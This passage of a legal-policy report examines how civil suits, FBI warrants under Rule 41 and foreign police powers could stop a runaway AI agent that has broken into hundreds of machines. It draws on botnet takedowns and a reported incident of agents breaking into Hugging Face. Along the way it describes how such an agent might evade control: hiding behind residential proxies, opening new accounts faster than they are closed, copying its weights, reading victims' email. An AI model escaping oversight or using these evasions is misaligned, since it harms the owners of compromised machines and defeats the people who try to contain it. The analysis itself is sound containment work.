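In many later cases the court let the plaintiff redirect the domains to a safe server, called a sinkhole. Infected computers then contact the sinkhole instead of the criminals and get no new instructions. Their connections reveal their IP addresses, which the plaintiff can pass to internet providers, who can warn the owners. In the 2012 case against the Zeus botnets, the court barred Microsoft from reading the redirected traffic, except to identify the domain names.

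Once the Waledac domains were down, Microsoft had to notify the people it had sued. It emailed every address in the registration records, published the court papers on a website and served notice in China, where many of the domains were supposedly registered. The domain owners had until 8 March to object. One man said he had handed control of his domain to someone else and knew nothing about the botnet. Microsoft bought the domain from him, helped him clean his computer and reported this to the court on 5 March.

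The operators never appeared in court, though they tried to knock Microsoft's law firm offline. On 27 October the court gave Microsoft permanent ownership of 276 domains by default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant does not respond.

Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) reports no new infections after the takedown. But at the end of August, six months later, about 58,000 IP addresses still showed signs of infection. Slides from a 2011 ICANN meeting put the number of computers cut off at 70,000 to 90,000. IP addresses don't match computers one to one, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest most of the computers still had the program on them.

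### TrickBot, RaccoonO365 and IPIDEA

TrickBot, which spread ransomware, had infected more than a million devices by 2020. Microsoft obtained a court order against its infrastructure on 6 October, four weeks before the US presidential election (Bajak, 2020, *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet*). Microsoft's case included a copyright claim for the first time, because TrickBot used the company's code. Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020) explains that more countries have copyright laws than computer crime laws, so the same claim could work abroad.

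The Trickbot order named IP addresses and told data centres in six states to disable the servers behind them. It also let Microsoft send the data centres new addresses as the operators moved, according to *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* (Lubin and Marinotti, 2021). By 18 October, the operators had tried to add 59 replacement servers, and Microsoft had got 58 of them disabled. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) describes finding new servers and shutting them down in under three hours. One hosting provider acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft.

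Seven of the original 69 servers were harder to deal with because they were infected routers and similar devices belonging to other people, and internet providers had to clean them without cutting off the owners. TrickBot survived, and in March 2021 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned of a new TrickBot phishing campaign.

RaccoonO365 was a service that sold kits for making fake Microsoft login pages. In this case Microsoft could name a defendant, a man in Nigeria it had identified as the leader, and it also sued four John Does. HIPAA Journal lists claims under the CFAA, the federal racketeering statute and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. Health-ISAC, a non-profit that shares threat information among health organisations, joined the suit because criminals had used the kits against at least 20 American healthcare organisations. Microsoft expected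 the group to rebuild and planned further legal action. Investigations led to arrests in Nigeria that December.

In January 2026, Google acted against IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks. These networks sell access to people's home devices, usually without the owners' knowledge, so that customers' traffic seems to come from ordinary households. A runaway agent could use one to hide where it was working from. Uren (2026), in *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal*, reports that Google got court orders against the domains that controlled the devices and those that advertised the service. Google also used Android's built-in protection against apps containing IPIDEA's code, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the court orders.

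| Case | From filing to effect | What the plaintiff disabled | What remained or came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac (2010) | Order the same day; domains offline within 48 hours | 277 domains | No new infections seen; about 58,000 IP addresses still infected after six months |
| TrickBot (2020) | Order on 6 October; action announced on 12 October | 120 of 128 known servers by 18 October | 59 attempted replacements in the first week; new campaigns by March 2021 |
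| RaccoonO365 (2025) | Microsoft did not give a filing date; seizure announced on 16 September | 338 websites | Microsoft expected rebuilding but published no figure |
| IPIDEA (2026) | Google did not give a filing date; action announced on 28 January | Dozens of domains; an expected nine million Android devices lost to the network | Google published no figure |

Google (2026) wrote in July that individual networks had proved resilient after the IPIDEA action, because operators who lose devices buy capacity from their competitors. An agent with money or stolen payment details could do the same.

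The times in the table exclude preparation, which is usually the slow part. CSIS's *Civil Takedowns*, by Sezaneh Seymour, attributes the delay to custom-made paperwork, judges who expect different kinds of evidence, and costs that only a few large companies are willing to pay. Seymour wants Congress to create a specialised court and suggests a lower standard of proof for quick, reversible measures. The lower standard would work well against a runaway agent, since a plaintiff with two days of logs could get a server suspended and prove the rest of the case later.

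### The No-IP outage

No-IP gives people a fixed web name for a home computer whose IP address keeps changing. In 2014 Microsoft found criminals using about 18,000 of these names to control malware. It obtained a court order without notice to No-IP and took over the domains, which also contained innocent users' names. Microsoft meant to block only the malicious names, but the filtering failed. Lubin and Marinotti cite an estimate by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that nearly five million innocent names stopped working, more than 250 for every suspect one.

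Hogan-Burney and Ramsey (2023) defend Microsoft's programme in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*. Hogan-Burney was a general manager at Microsoft, and Ramsey is a litigator in such cases. They call the outage brief and blame it on how Microsoft carried out the order. They also say Microsoft could not contact No-IP beforehand because the provider seemed to be complicit. That is hard to reconcile with the settlement in July 2014, when Microsoft said it was confident that No-IP's owner had not knowingly been involved. No-IP said at the time that it would have blocked the malicious names if Microsoft had asked.

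Lubin and Marinotti argue that a judge who hears only one side can't properly check a long list of addresses. The bonds that plaintiffs post to compensate anyone wrongly restrained have been only $50,000 to $250,000. Spread over five million names, $250,000 would come to five cents each. Lubin and Marinotti propose that independent experts advise the judge and that hosting companies get a chance to speak for their customers. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that judges do question witnesses, and that Microsoft now checks its targets with governments and security researchers first.

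The proposal to hear the hosting company makes sense for a runaway agent. An ordinary cloud provider has no reason to warn the agent, and it can tell the court which other customers an order would affect.

### Who could sue over a runaway agent, and whom

In the running example, the best plaintiff is the cloud company with the three hijacked accounts, because the agent is using its computers and investigating would quickly cost it more than $5,000. The dental practice has probably lost too little for a CFAA suit, but it might try a trespass claim in state court. Microsoft's position would be weaker than it was against Waledac. If the agent runs quietly on Windows computers, without sending spam or pretending to be Microsoft, Microsoft has no obvious trademark claim to support a surprise seizure under the Lanham Act.

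If the agent has copied its own weights out, the developer might have a claim as well. Since 2016, federal trade secret law has allowed judges to order a surprise seizure in extraordinary circumstances to stop a secret from spreading. But the order must target someone who took the secret improperly or conspired to do so, and the owner of a compromised host has done neither.

Finding a defendant is harder. At first the victim usually can't tell whether a person is directing the attack, so it can sue unnamed "John Doe" defendants in good faith. Hugging Face was in this position for about a week in July 2026. It could have asked a court for an order to shut down the container the agents were using at Modal, although calling Modal would probably have been faster.

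Once the plaintiff learns who the developer is, its lawyers must tell the judge, because lawyers at a one-sided hearing have to disclose even the facts that hurt their case. Secrecy also becomes harder to justify, since a company with a registered office is unlikely to move the command server overnight. The plaintiff could argue that the agent might learn of the hearing by reading the developer's email. That might persuade a judge, but the plaintiff could avoid email by telephoning the developer's lawyers.

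The claims also get weaker. Trespass, like the CFAA, requires an intentional act, and a negligence claim would face the usual objection to recovering purely financial losses. A judge who doubts that the plaintiff will win may refuse the emergency order, even if everyone agrees that the agent should be stopped.

The worst case is an agent running on publicly downloaded weights with nobody directing it. A court cannot enter judgment against software, and the All Writs Act only lets a court issue orders in support of a case it already has. The plaintiff could try to find and sue a person who launched the agent, or sue a business that carelessly let the agent use its service. Microsoft brought a similar suit in 2011 against a company whose customers used its web addresses for the Kelihos botnet. The company settled and agreed to check who its customers were. Trademark law also allows a suit against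 a domain name itself if its owner cannot be found, but only if the name violates somebody's trademark.

### An agent that uses ordinary services

Waledac's domains had almost no legitimate use, so VeriSign could disable them without much harm. But the agents in the 2026 incidents passed messages through a package server, a public dataset and ordinary storage accounts. Seizing the domain of a service like these would cause an outage like No-IP's, but larger. The order would therefore have to name individual accounts or files, which the provider can usually suspend under its own terms without a court order.

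On 2 July 2026, Google acted against NetNut, a residential proxy network that had used Google accounts to control its malware. Google says its actions included disabling those accounts, for which it cites only its own terms of service. It had gone to court over the domains behind IPIDEA, another residential proxy network.

A court order is still useful if a provider refuses to act or fears that its customer will sue. According to Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, American companies hosting malicious infrastructure have generally insisted on one. If the three hijacked accounts were with different companies, a single order could also make all three act at the same time.

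A court order could also help in arrangement B, where the agent buys access to a model. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes a group that stole customers' keys to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud and resold the access. Microsoft could presumably cancel the keys itself, but it obtained a court order to seize the domains where the group sold them.

The agent may replace whatever the court takes away. Suppose it opens a new account every 30 minutes and the plaintiff needs three hours to find and close each one, about as long as Microsoft needed for TrickBot's new servers. Six accounts would be open at any time. The plaintiff could keep up if it needed only six minutes per account, but it would have to spot each new one almost immediately. In some cases the judge appoints a court monitor, who lets Microsoft seize new domains quickly as they appear. A monitor would also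 help against an agent, but would need to work nights and weekends.

### The hosts stay compromised

Two days after the Waledac order, Cranton (2010) wrote for Microsoft in *Cracking Down on Botnets* that the operation "hasn't cleaned the infected computers". A similar order wouldn't clean the 300 hosts in the running example either. If the hosts had been reporting to a domain, a sinkhole could reveal the addresses of the 20 that nobody has found, but the owners would still have to remove the agent's programs.

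In arrangement C, a takedown might not slow the agent down, because the hosts may not need a command server. A judge could order American hosting companies to disconnect the machines, as in the TrickBot case, but disconnecting a dental practice's only server also shuts down the practice. The 70 German and 30 Japanese hosts are largely beyond the court's authority. In the Zeus case, the court used the wording "respectfully requests, but does not order" for foreign domain registries.

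Microsoft's 2013 case against the Citadel botnet is probably the closest a private plaintiff has come to changing victims' machines. Citadel stopped infected computers from reaching antivirus websites. Microsoft's sinkhole sent them a new settings file that lifted the block, and some researchers objected that Microsoft was altering strangers' computers without the owners' consent. The owners still had to remove Citadel themselves. No private company appears to have obtained a civil order to delete a program from strangers' computers, although the FBI has deleted programs this way under search warrants.

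## Government removal from victims' machines by warrant

The FBI's power to delete an intruder's program from victims' computers developed in stages. In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the government send commands to computers infected with Coreflood, a program that recorded keystrokes to steal banking passwords. The commands paused Coreflood without deleting it. By 2021 the FBI was deleting intruders' files under search warrants and telling the owners afterwards.

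### Coreflood: stop commands, with deletion only by consent

The Coreflood malware had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, the government seized five command servers and 29 domains. Infected computers would have kept collecting passwords even without a response from their command servers, so the court also let the government run a substitute server. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the substitute server, the server sent back a command that stopped Coreflood.

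The command stopped Coreflood only until the computer restarted. Coreflood then ran again, and the server had to repeat the command. But Coreflood could no longer update itself, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up. Owners could opt out "if for some reason they want to keep Coreflood running on their computers".

The government was more careful about deletion. The Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) describes a form on which identifiable victims could ask the FBI to remove the program. The substitute server would send an uninstall command only to the computers of people who had signed it. The department told the judge about this plan but did not ask for permission, because it considered the owners' written consent sufficient.

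By 22 April, ten days after the operation began, infected computers in the United States were contacting the server nearly 90 percent less often. Contacts from foreign computers fell by more than 75 percent, although those computers received no stop command. Much of the decline therefore probably came from antivirus updates and owners cleaning their machines. The experience of one hospital network is better evidence that the stop command helped. The network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers, and because the program was no longer running, staff could investigate without first having to stop the loss of data.

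### Gameover Zeus and the limits of injunctions

The Coreflood order was a civil injunction based on 18 U.S.C. § 1345, which lets the Attorney General sue over certain frauds, and § 2521, which lets the Attorney General sue over illegal interception of communications. Under both statutes, a judge may act before the case is decided to prevent "a continuing and substantial injury".

In 2014 the government used the same statutes against Gameover Zeus, a botnet that had cost American victims more than $100 million. Its infected computers passed orders to one another. As a backup, the program generated 1,000 new web addresses at least once a week and tried them until one responded. Researchers worked out the formula that generated the addresses, so the court could redirect ones the criminals had not yet registered. The court issued its first order on 28 May. The U.S. District Court for the Western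 District of Pennsylvania's *Fourth Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2015) shows that the judge was still updating the order 15 months later. The order allowed the government to record which computers contacted the redirected addresses, but not to collect the content of their messages.

The Justice Department argued that this kind of operation needed no warrant in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, from a 2015 case against another banking botnet, Dridex. It said that recording addresses is not a search, because people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, and that the operation would not seize anything, because the owners' computers would keep working exactly as before. This argument is reasonable for redirecting traffic but weaker for deleting a file, even one the owner never wanted.

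The statutes authorizing injunctions also did not cover every botnet. *Assuring Authority for Courts to Shut Down Botnets*, by Leslie Caldwell, then head of the department's Criminal Division, explained that criminals might use a botnet to steal company secrets or flood websites with traffic without committing fraud or illegal wiretapping. The administration proposed to allow injunctions against hacking that affected 100 or more computers. A bill with the same threshold was before Congress in 2021 and 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), but it did not pass.

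### The 2016 change to Rule 41

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure used to let a judge authorise a search, in normal circumstances, only within the judge's own district. The Justice Department complained in *Ensuring Botnets Are Not "Too Big to Investigate"* that investigators who wanted to search a nationwide botnet might have needed identical warrants in all 94 districts. The rule was also an obstacle when investigators didn't know where a computer was. In 2013 a magistrate judge refused the FBI a warrant to hack such a computer, partly for this reason (Lerner 2016, *A Warrant to Hack*). The department proposed changing the rule five months later, and the change took effect on 1 December 2016.

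The new Rule 41(b)(6) lets one magistrate judge authorise remote searches in other districts in two situations. Part (A) applies when someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or data is. Part (B) was written for botnets. The table applies Part (B) and the accompanying notice rule to the 180 American hosts in the running example.

| Wording | Meaning | The 180 American hosts |
|---|---|---|
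| "any district where activities related to a crime may have occurred" | The judge's district must have some connection with the suspected crime | A judge in any of the seven districts could qualify |
| "use remote access to search" and "seize or copy" | Investigators may enter from outside and take or copy data | Covers deletion only if deleting a program counts as seizing it |
| "in an investigation of a violation" of section 1030(a)(5) | The investigation must concern the CFAA's damage offences | Doubtful if no person meant the agent to break in |
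| "protected computers that have been damaged without authorization" | The intrusion must have impaired data, a program or a system | Probably met where the agent installed software; less clear where it only used a stolen password |
| "located in five or more districts" | The damaged machines must be spread widely | Met, because the hosts are in seven districts |
| "reasonable efforts to serve a copy of the warrant" | Investigators must try to tell the owner, possibly by electronic means | The FBI could go through hosting and internet providers |

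Part (B) doesn't mention deletion. In a 2022 case against Cyclops Blink, a botnet run by Russian military intelligence, prosecutors told the judge that the malware was itself electronically stored information, as well as evidence of the hacking and a tool used to commit it. On that theory, the FBI could seize the malware by copying it and removing the original.

The ordinary constitutional requirements still apply. The FBI must describe the places it will search and the things it will seize, and must show probable cause, which the Supreme Court has called a "fair probability", a lower standard than "more likely than not". Investigators normally have 14 days to carry out the warrant, and need a good reason to carry it out at night. A judge may let them delay telling the owner, generally for up to 30 days, if immediate notice could have an adverse result such as the destruction of evidence.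 A delay would be useful against an agent that reads its victims' email, since it could see a notice sent there.

### What the FBI has changed on victims' machines

The table compares six operations. All of them were aimed at programs or settings that people had deliberately put on the machines.

| Operation | American machines | What the FBI did | Testing and side effects | Notice to owners | What remained |
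|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange web shells (2021) | Hundreds of email servers | Copied and deleted web shells, small programs that let hackers return | Command designed to delete only the web shell | Afterwards, by email or through providers | The original flaw and any other malware |
| Snake (2023) | No American total in the announcement | Made Russian spying software overwrite its own essential parts | FBI said the rest of the computer was unaffected | Afterwards, from the FBI | Other malware; stolen passwords that could let the spies back in |
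| QakBot (2023) | More than 200,000 infected | Redirected them to FBI servers, which sent an uninstaller | Uninstaller limited to QakBot | Public announcement and websites for checking stolen passwords | Other malware; new QakBot emails by December 2023 |
| Flax Typhoon (2024) | Part of a botnet of over 200,000 devices worldwide | Sent disabling commands through the hackers' own servers | Extensive tests; no effect on normal functions reported | Through internet providers | Devices that new malware could infect |
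| PlugX (2025) | About 4,250 computers | Triggered the malware's own self-delete command | Tests before use; no effect on normal functions reported | Through internet providers | Infected USB drives that could bring it back |
| Masquerade (2026) | Routers in more than 23 states | Reset hijacked settings and blocked the hackers' way in | Tests on the affected hardware and firmware | Through internet providers | Changes that a factory reset would undo |

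The FBI has gradually made more changes to victims' machines. In 2021 it left the Exchange servers unpatched, so a hacker could have broken in again. Operation Masquerade, announced in April 2026, targeted TP-Link routers that Russian military intelligence had altered so that people looking for real websites could end up on fake login pages. The Justice Department says the FBI sent commands that collected evidence, restored the correct settings and stopped the hackers from getting back in the same way. MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped to test the commands. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the FBI changed thousands of routers without their owners' prior knowledge. Resetting a router's configuration is hard to describe as searching, seizing or copying anything, so Masquerade stretches the wording of Rule 41 further than the Exchange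 operation did.

The FBI doesn't always need to access every infected machine. In the Cyclops Blink botnet, a small number of compromised devices passed orders to thousands of others. The FBI removed the malware from those few devices and blocked remote access to them, which cut off the others. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes how the authorities disrupted the command infrastructure of four botnets in March 2026. In the running example, this approach would mean dealing with the three hijacked cloud accounts before entering any of the 180 hosts.

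Most of these operations were slow compared with how fast a runaway agent could act. Microsoft disclosed the Exchange flaws on 2 March 2021, and the FBI's removal became public six weeks later, on 13 April. The PlugX operation took nine warrants, from August 2024 to 3 January 2025. A judge can approve a warrant within hours, but the FBI first has to work out which machines to enter and how to clean them safely.

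### Privacy objections and the government's replies

Critics said the 2016 change weakened the traditional requirements that a warrant specify what investigators will search and that a judge normally authorise only nearby searches. The ABA Journal said the new rule "effectively does away with these standards in hacking cases". The Justice Department replied in *Additional Considerations Regarding the Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* that the rule only determines which court can hear the application. It said that one warrant could already cover several places and that the Constitution would still forbid indiscriminate searches.

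The reply describes the rule correctly but leaves open how specific a warrant for 200,000 computers can be. Coppage's *The New Rule 41* notes that the committee that changed the rule left such questions to later court decisions. Courts have issued few such decisions, probably because the people best placed to object seldom have a reason to go to court. The department says judges can review a warrant afterwards if prosecutors use the evidence at trial. But nobody is prosecuting the owner of a cleaned router, who is a victim and may never learn what the FBI did.

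Members of Congress from both parties also asked in 2016 how the department would avoid shopping for friendly judges. It has since gone back to the same courts. The Western District of Pennsylvania issued the Cyclops Blink and Flax Typhoon warrants, and the Eastern District issued those for PlugX and Masquerade. This may only be because experienced cybercrime prosecutors work there.

Some people object to the government entering victims' computers at all. After Cyclops Blink, the law professor Scott Shackelford told reporters that the FBI could now "hack into computers at will" without a specific search warrant, according to SC Magazine. He exaggerated, since the FBI had a warrant for the operation. The department replies that police may already search an innocent victim's property, and that it "would be strange if the law forbade searching the scene of a crime". That is a good argument for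 collecting evidence. But what the FBI did in Masquerade was closer to changing the locks on a burgled house without asking the owner, which police don't usually do when they search one.

The department accepts that an online operation can never be free of unintended damage, and says it tests its tools first. The risk grows with the number of machines. A command that broke one machine in a thousand would probably break none of the 180 hosts, but it would break about 200 of the 200,000 American computers infected with QakBot. Owners of damaged machines would have trouble getting compensation, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, the usual basis for suing the government over negligence, excludes many decisions that involve official discretion.

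### A break-in that nobody intended

The culprits in all six operations in the table were Russian spies, Chinese hackers or criminals, so prosecutors could easily show that somebody had broken the law on purpose. They might not be able to show this for a runaway agent.

Every version of the damage offence in section 1030(a)(5) requires a person who intended either the damage or the unauthorised entry, and a runaway agent's developer may have intended neither. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) called the Hugging Face break-in "accidental". If it was, there may have been no section 1030(a)(5) violation to investigate, even if the agents damaged the servers as badly as a criminal would have.

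Part (B) of the new rule would then not apply, because it covers only investigations of this offence. The FBI could get round that by applying separately to judges in each of the seven districts, which is far easier than applying in 94. But ordinary search warrants also depend on a crime, because Rule 41 only lets investigators take evidence of a crime, illegally held items, and property that somebody used or meant to use to commit a crime. If there was no crime, the agent's files fit none of these categories.

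In practice, this difficulty may arise only once the source of a break-in is known. Until then, a judge can reasonably infer that someone intended a break-in at 300 computers. During the Hugging Face incident, a warrant application would have looked fairly ordinary until 20 July, when the companies identified the agents as OpenAI's. After that, the FBI would have had to include OpenAI's explanation, because omitting a fact that undermines probable cause can invalidate a warrant. A developer that promptly and honestly reports an escaped agent could therefore make it harder for the FBI to remove that agent from other people's machines.

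Investigators could still argue that "an investigation of a violation" includes an honest attempt to find out whether there was one, though they would need probable cause. Their case would be much stronger if the developer's staff had kept the agent running after learning where it was. It would also be strong if a criminal had launched the agent to break into computers and then lost control of it, because that person intended the first intrusions. No published court decision appears to deal with a warrant for an agent that nobody meant to release.

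Congress could change the underlying offence, as the pending bill on AI agents would. But if it put a new offence for careless developers outside section 1030(a)(5), part (B) of Rule 41 would still not cover it unless someone also amended the rule.

### Ways round the intent problem

The injunctions used against Coreflood and Gameover Zeus don't help much. In the Dridex case the government had to show fraud and illegal wiretapping, both of which require intent, and the Gameover Zeus court found that the defendants had infected computers "intentionally". Caldwell's proposal would not have solved this either. The 180 American hosts exceed its 100-computer threshold, but the government would still have to show that someone was violating the hacking law.

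Getting the owners' consent would avoid the problem, because the FBI can act on consent whether or not there was a crime. It could reuse the consent form from the Coreflood botnet case. Within 11 days of the Coreflood seizures, the FBI had used public records to match the IP addresses of infected computers to hundreds of businesses, about 30 colleges and universities and about 20 healthcare organisations. Reaching home users would take longer, and some owners would never reply.

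The police may not need a warrant in an emergency. ABA Journal's *Courts in a muddle over 4th Amendment's community caretaking exception* lists exigent circumstances among the exceptions to the warrant requirement. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court said firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant, and in *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006) it let police enter a home without one to protect someone from injury. Neither rule requires the emergency to involve a crime. By analogy, the FBI could probably access a hospital's server without a warrant if an AI agent running on it was about to shut down medical equipment and nobody at the hospital could be reached.

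When police search without a warrant in an emergency, courts usually ask why they didn't get one first, particularly since judges can issue warrants by telephone. That objection would be weaker here if the judge had no power to issue a warrant, but the FBI would still have to show an emergency for each machine it entered. A dental practice's server probably would not qualify if it were only storing the agent's files, but it might if it were attacking a hospital. The community caretaking exception, which covers some police work unrelated to crime, is less likely to help. In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to treat it as a general permission to enter homes, where many compromised routers and television boxes are.

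The FBI might also be able to avoid a search or seizure. With the cloud company's agreement, it could take over the three hijacked accounts and leave a stop instruction there for the hosts to collect. It could argue, as it did in the Dridex case, that the owners' computers would keep working normally. The government did something similar to Coreflood, but with a court order. Without one, the FBI would be relying on an untested argument that stopping an unwanted program doesn't interfere with the owner's property.

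The cleanest solution would be a new kind of warrant. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court accepted that a judge can authorise a housing inspection without suspicion of crime if the inspection meets reasonable public standards. Congress could similarly let a judge approve the removal of a program that is running without the computer owner's permission and is likely to cause serious harm, regardless of who launched it. The judge could require evidence that the FBI had tested its removal method. No such warrant appears to exist.

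### Removing an agent that adapts

A warrant also has to describe what the FBI may delete. This was fairly easy in the Exchange operation because the command was designed to delete only the web shell, which the FBI identified by its exact location on the server, according to CyberScoop. PlugX was convenient because its developers had built in a command to delete it.

An agent may leave different programs on every host. It may also create user accounts, change the owner's files or work entirely through software already there. If the warrant lists particular files, the FBI could miss whatever the agent added the next day. A warrant for everything the agent has created or changed would be more complete, but it could cover the dental practice's appointment book if the agent had edited it. The developer's logs would help in arrangement A, since they may record what the agent did on each machine.

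Testing would also be harder than it was for Masquerade, where the FBI could test its commands on the affected router models. The 180 hosts might include old Windows servers, home devices and rented cloud machines, and a command that is safe on one could break another. If the FBI spent a day testing on each of 20 types of machine, one team would need 20 days, longer than the 14 days a warrant normally lasts.

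The people running the Dridex botnet could update nearly all of it within 24 hours, and they did so after the authorities took down Gameover Zeus. During the Flax Typhoon operation, the hackers tried to stop the FBI by flooding its systems with traffic. An AI agent that noticed the removal of its programs from one host might change those on the others within minutes. The FBI would therefore do best to act on all the hosts at once, under a warrant that describes the programs both by name and by behavior, such as contacting the three hijacked accounts.

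In arrangement C, the model's weights might be the easiest thing to identify. They take up a lot of space, and unaltered copies have the same digital fingerprint on every host. If the weights belong to an unreleased model, the machine's owner is unlikely to have a legitimate copy. Weights from an open-weight model such as Qwen are harder to attribute to the agent, because the owner may have downloaded them for their own use. Deleting the weights would stop the agent from running on that host but would leave any accounts the agent had created.

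Blocking an agent's connections is less precise than deleting its files, but easier to undo. In a 2024 operation against Russian hackers who had taken over Ubiquiti routers, the Justice Department temporarily changed the routers' firewall rules to keep the hackers out until the owners could secure the devices. A similar block would work best under arrangements A and B, because the FBI could cut a host off from the model without first finding all the agent's files.

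Automated removal might be able to keep up with an agent. DARPA, the US military's research agency, explored this in a programme called HACCS, which is now complete. It considered existing clean-up methods too slow for large botnets, and existing "active defense" methods too imprecise to be safe. The programme had three aims:

- Identify infected networks and the devices on them accurately enough to infer which known flaws they had.
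- Develop ways to enter those networks through known flaws without disrupting normal use.
- Build software agents that could move through the networks on their own and neutralise malware with as few side effects as possible.

DARPA wanted HACCS to work even if the owners didn't know about the infection and took no part in removing it. There is no public report of the FBI using a HACCS agent on victims' machines. Under Rule 41, the main problem would be that the software can choose where to go next. If it moved from the dental practice's server to a patient's laptop on the same network, it might be searching a computer the judge had never considered. The FBI could restrict it to the machines named in the warrant, but would have to go back to the judge whenever the runaway agent reached a new one.

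## Machines in other countries

A Rule 41 warrant could cover the 180 American hosts in the running example, but not the 70 in Germany or the 30 in Japan. When the Justice Department proposed the 2016 change to the rule, it said it was not asking for power over computers in foreign countries. Under international law, police normally need a foreign state's consent to act on its territory, and most governments apply this to remote access too. Officers who act without consent may also break local law. An FBI agent who deleted a program from a server in Munich without German approval could be committing the same offences as anyone else who did so without permission.

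American courts may accept evidence that the FBI copies from computers abroad, even if the other country objects. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with fake job interviews and recorded their passwords as they typed. Agents then used the passwords to copy files from computers in Russia. A federal judge allowed the files as evidence, but Russia's security service later charged one of the agents with hacking.

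Investigators may not know which country a computer is in when they search it. In 2015 the FBI got one warrant from a judge in Virginia to search the computers of people who visited a child abuse website while hiding their locations. It searched more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. Part (A) of the new Rule 41 now allows searches like this under American law, and may cover the 20 unlocated hosts. It doesn't settle whether such searches are legal in other countries, and the FBI could search a host under a valid warrant and find out afterwards that it was in Moscow.

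### Asking the other country to act

The formal way to get help from another country is a mutual legal assistance request, which asks that country's authorities to act under their own law. In 2014 the Council of Europe's cybercrime committee found that replies normally took between 6 and 24 months. In arrangement C, 70 hosts would become about 700 in ten days if copies doubled every three days unchecked. These requests are also mainly for collecting evidence, so a request to delete a program would be unusual.

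The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main treaty on computer crime, provides some quicker options. Its members include the United States, Germany and Japan. Each member has a contact point that is available day and night, and members can ask one another to preserve data before it disappears. Preserving a server's data doesn't stop the agent running on it, though. A 2022 protocol provides faster emergency help for countries that have ratified it, but only when there is a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety.

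Article 32 of the Budapest Convention lets police access data stored in another member country without asking its government if the data is public. They may also access or receive other stored data with the voluntary consent of someone who has lawful authority to disclose it. With a German company's consent, the FBI could therefore copy the agent's logs from the company's server. According to guidance from the convention's committee, Article 32 doesn't apply when nobody knows where the data is. The article also doesn't mention deleting or changing data, but a company that wants the agent removed could avoid that problem by running the FBI's removal tool itself.

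The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, could extend cooperation to countries that never joined the Budapest Convention, such as Russia and China. It has its own network of contact points and rules on preserving and sharing data, and takes effect after 40 ratifications. But it has no equivalent of the Budapest Convention's Article 32. Under its Article 5, it also gives no country the right to do on another's territory what that country's law reserves for its own authorities. The convention could give the FBI contacts in more countries, but it wouldn't let the FBI clean machines there.

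Both treaties deal with crime, so if no person meant the agent to break in, the country receiving the request may doubt that an offence was committed, as an American judge might.

### What other countries' police may do

Several countries have gone further than the United States and written disruption or deletion into their statutes.

| Country | Who approves | What the power covers | Machines abroad or in an unknown place |
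|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Prosecutor, with an investigating judge's authorisation | Entering a computer that a suspect uses and, for serious crimes, making data inaccessible | Police may act while the location is unknown, but should ask the other state once they know it |
| Germany (2026 law, as introduced) | Federal police agencies; a court for many intrusions into private systems | Shutting systems down, redirecting traffic, and reading, deleting or altering data | The government expects some measures to affect systems abroad |
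| Japan (2025 laws) | An independent commission, normally in advance | Neutralising computers used in attacks | Police must consult the foreign minister first |
| Australia | A judge or tribunal member | Adding, copying, deleting or altering data to frustrate a crime | Police need a foreign official's consent, unless they can't determine the location |
| United Kingdom | A police chief or minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Equipment interference to obtain information | Intelligence agencies can get separate authorisation for acts abroad |

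The Dutch power, in force since 2019, doesn't suit a runaway agent well. Prosecutors could argue that an intruder is "using" a compromised host that somebody else owns, but they still need a suspect. Australia's data disruption warrants, created in 2021, don't require police to identify a suspect, though they do require an offence to disrupt. The British warrant, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, is designed for gathering information. To delete a program, British police would probably have to use an older power to interfere with property.

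Japan's law may be the best fit for a runaway agent because it depends more on the harm than on a culprit. Specially designated police officers can neutralise a computer used in an attack if leaving it alone could seriously harm people or property. They need the commission's approval, but if there is no time to get it, they can act first and notify the commission afterwards. The foreign minister must be consulted unless there is good reason to believe that the computer is in Japan, so this requirement also covers machines that nobody has located. The government had until November 2026 to bring these powers into force.

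### Germany's new law

Germany's parliament passed its law on 12 November 2026 with the votes of the governing parties (Knauth, *Aktive Cyberabwehr*, 2026). The upper house has also approved it (*Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*, 2026). The law takes effect the day after its official publication.

The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), as introduced in June, would let the federal criminal police (BKA) order the operator of a dangerous system to shut it down, with a fine of up to €500,000 for refusing. The BKA could also block or redirect traffic, and enter a system without the owner's knowledge to read, delete or alter data connected with an attack, including malicious programs, other attack tools, log files and stolen data. A copy of the agent's weights would presumably count as an attack tool.

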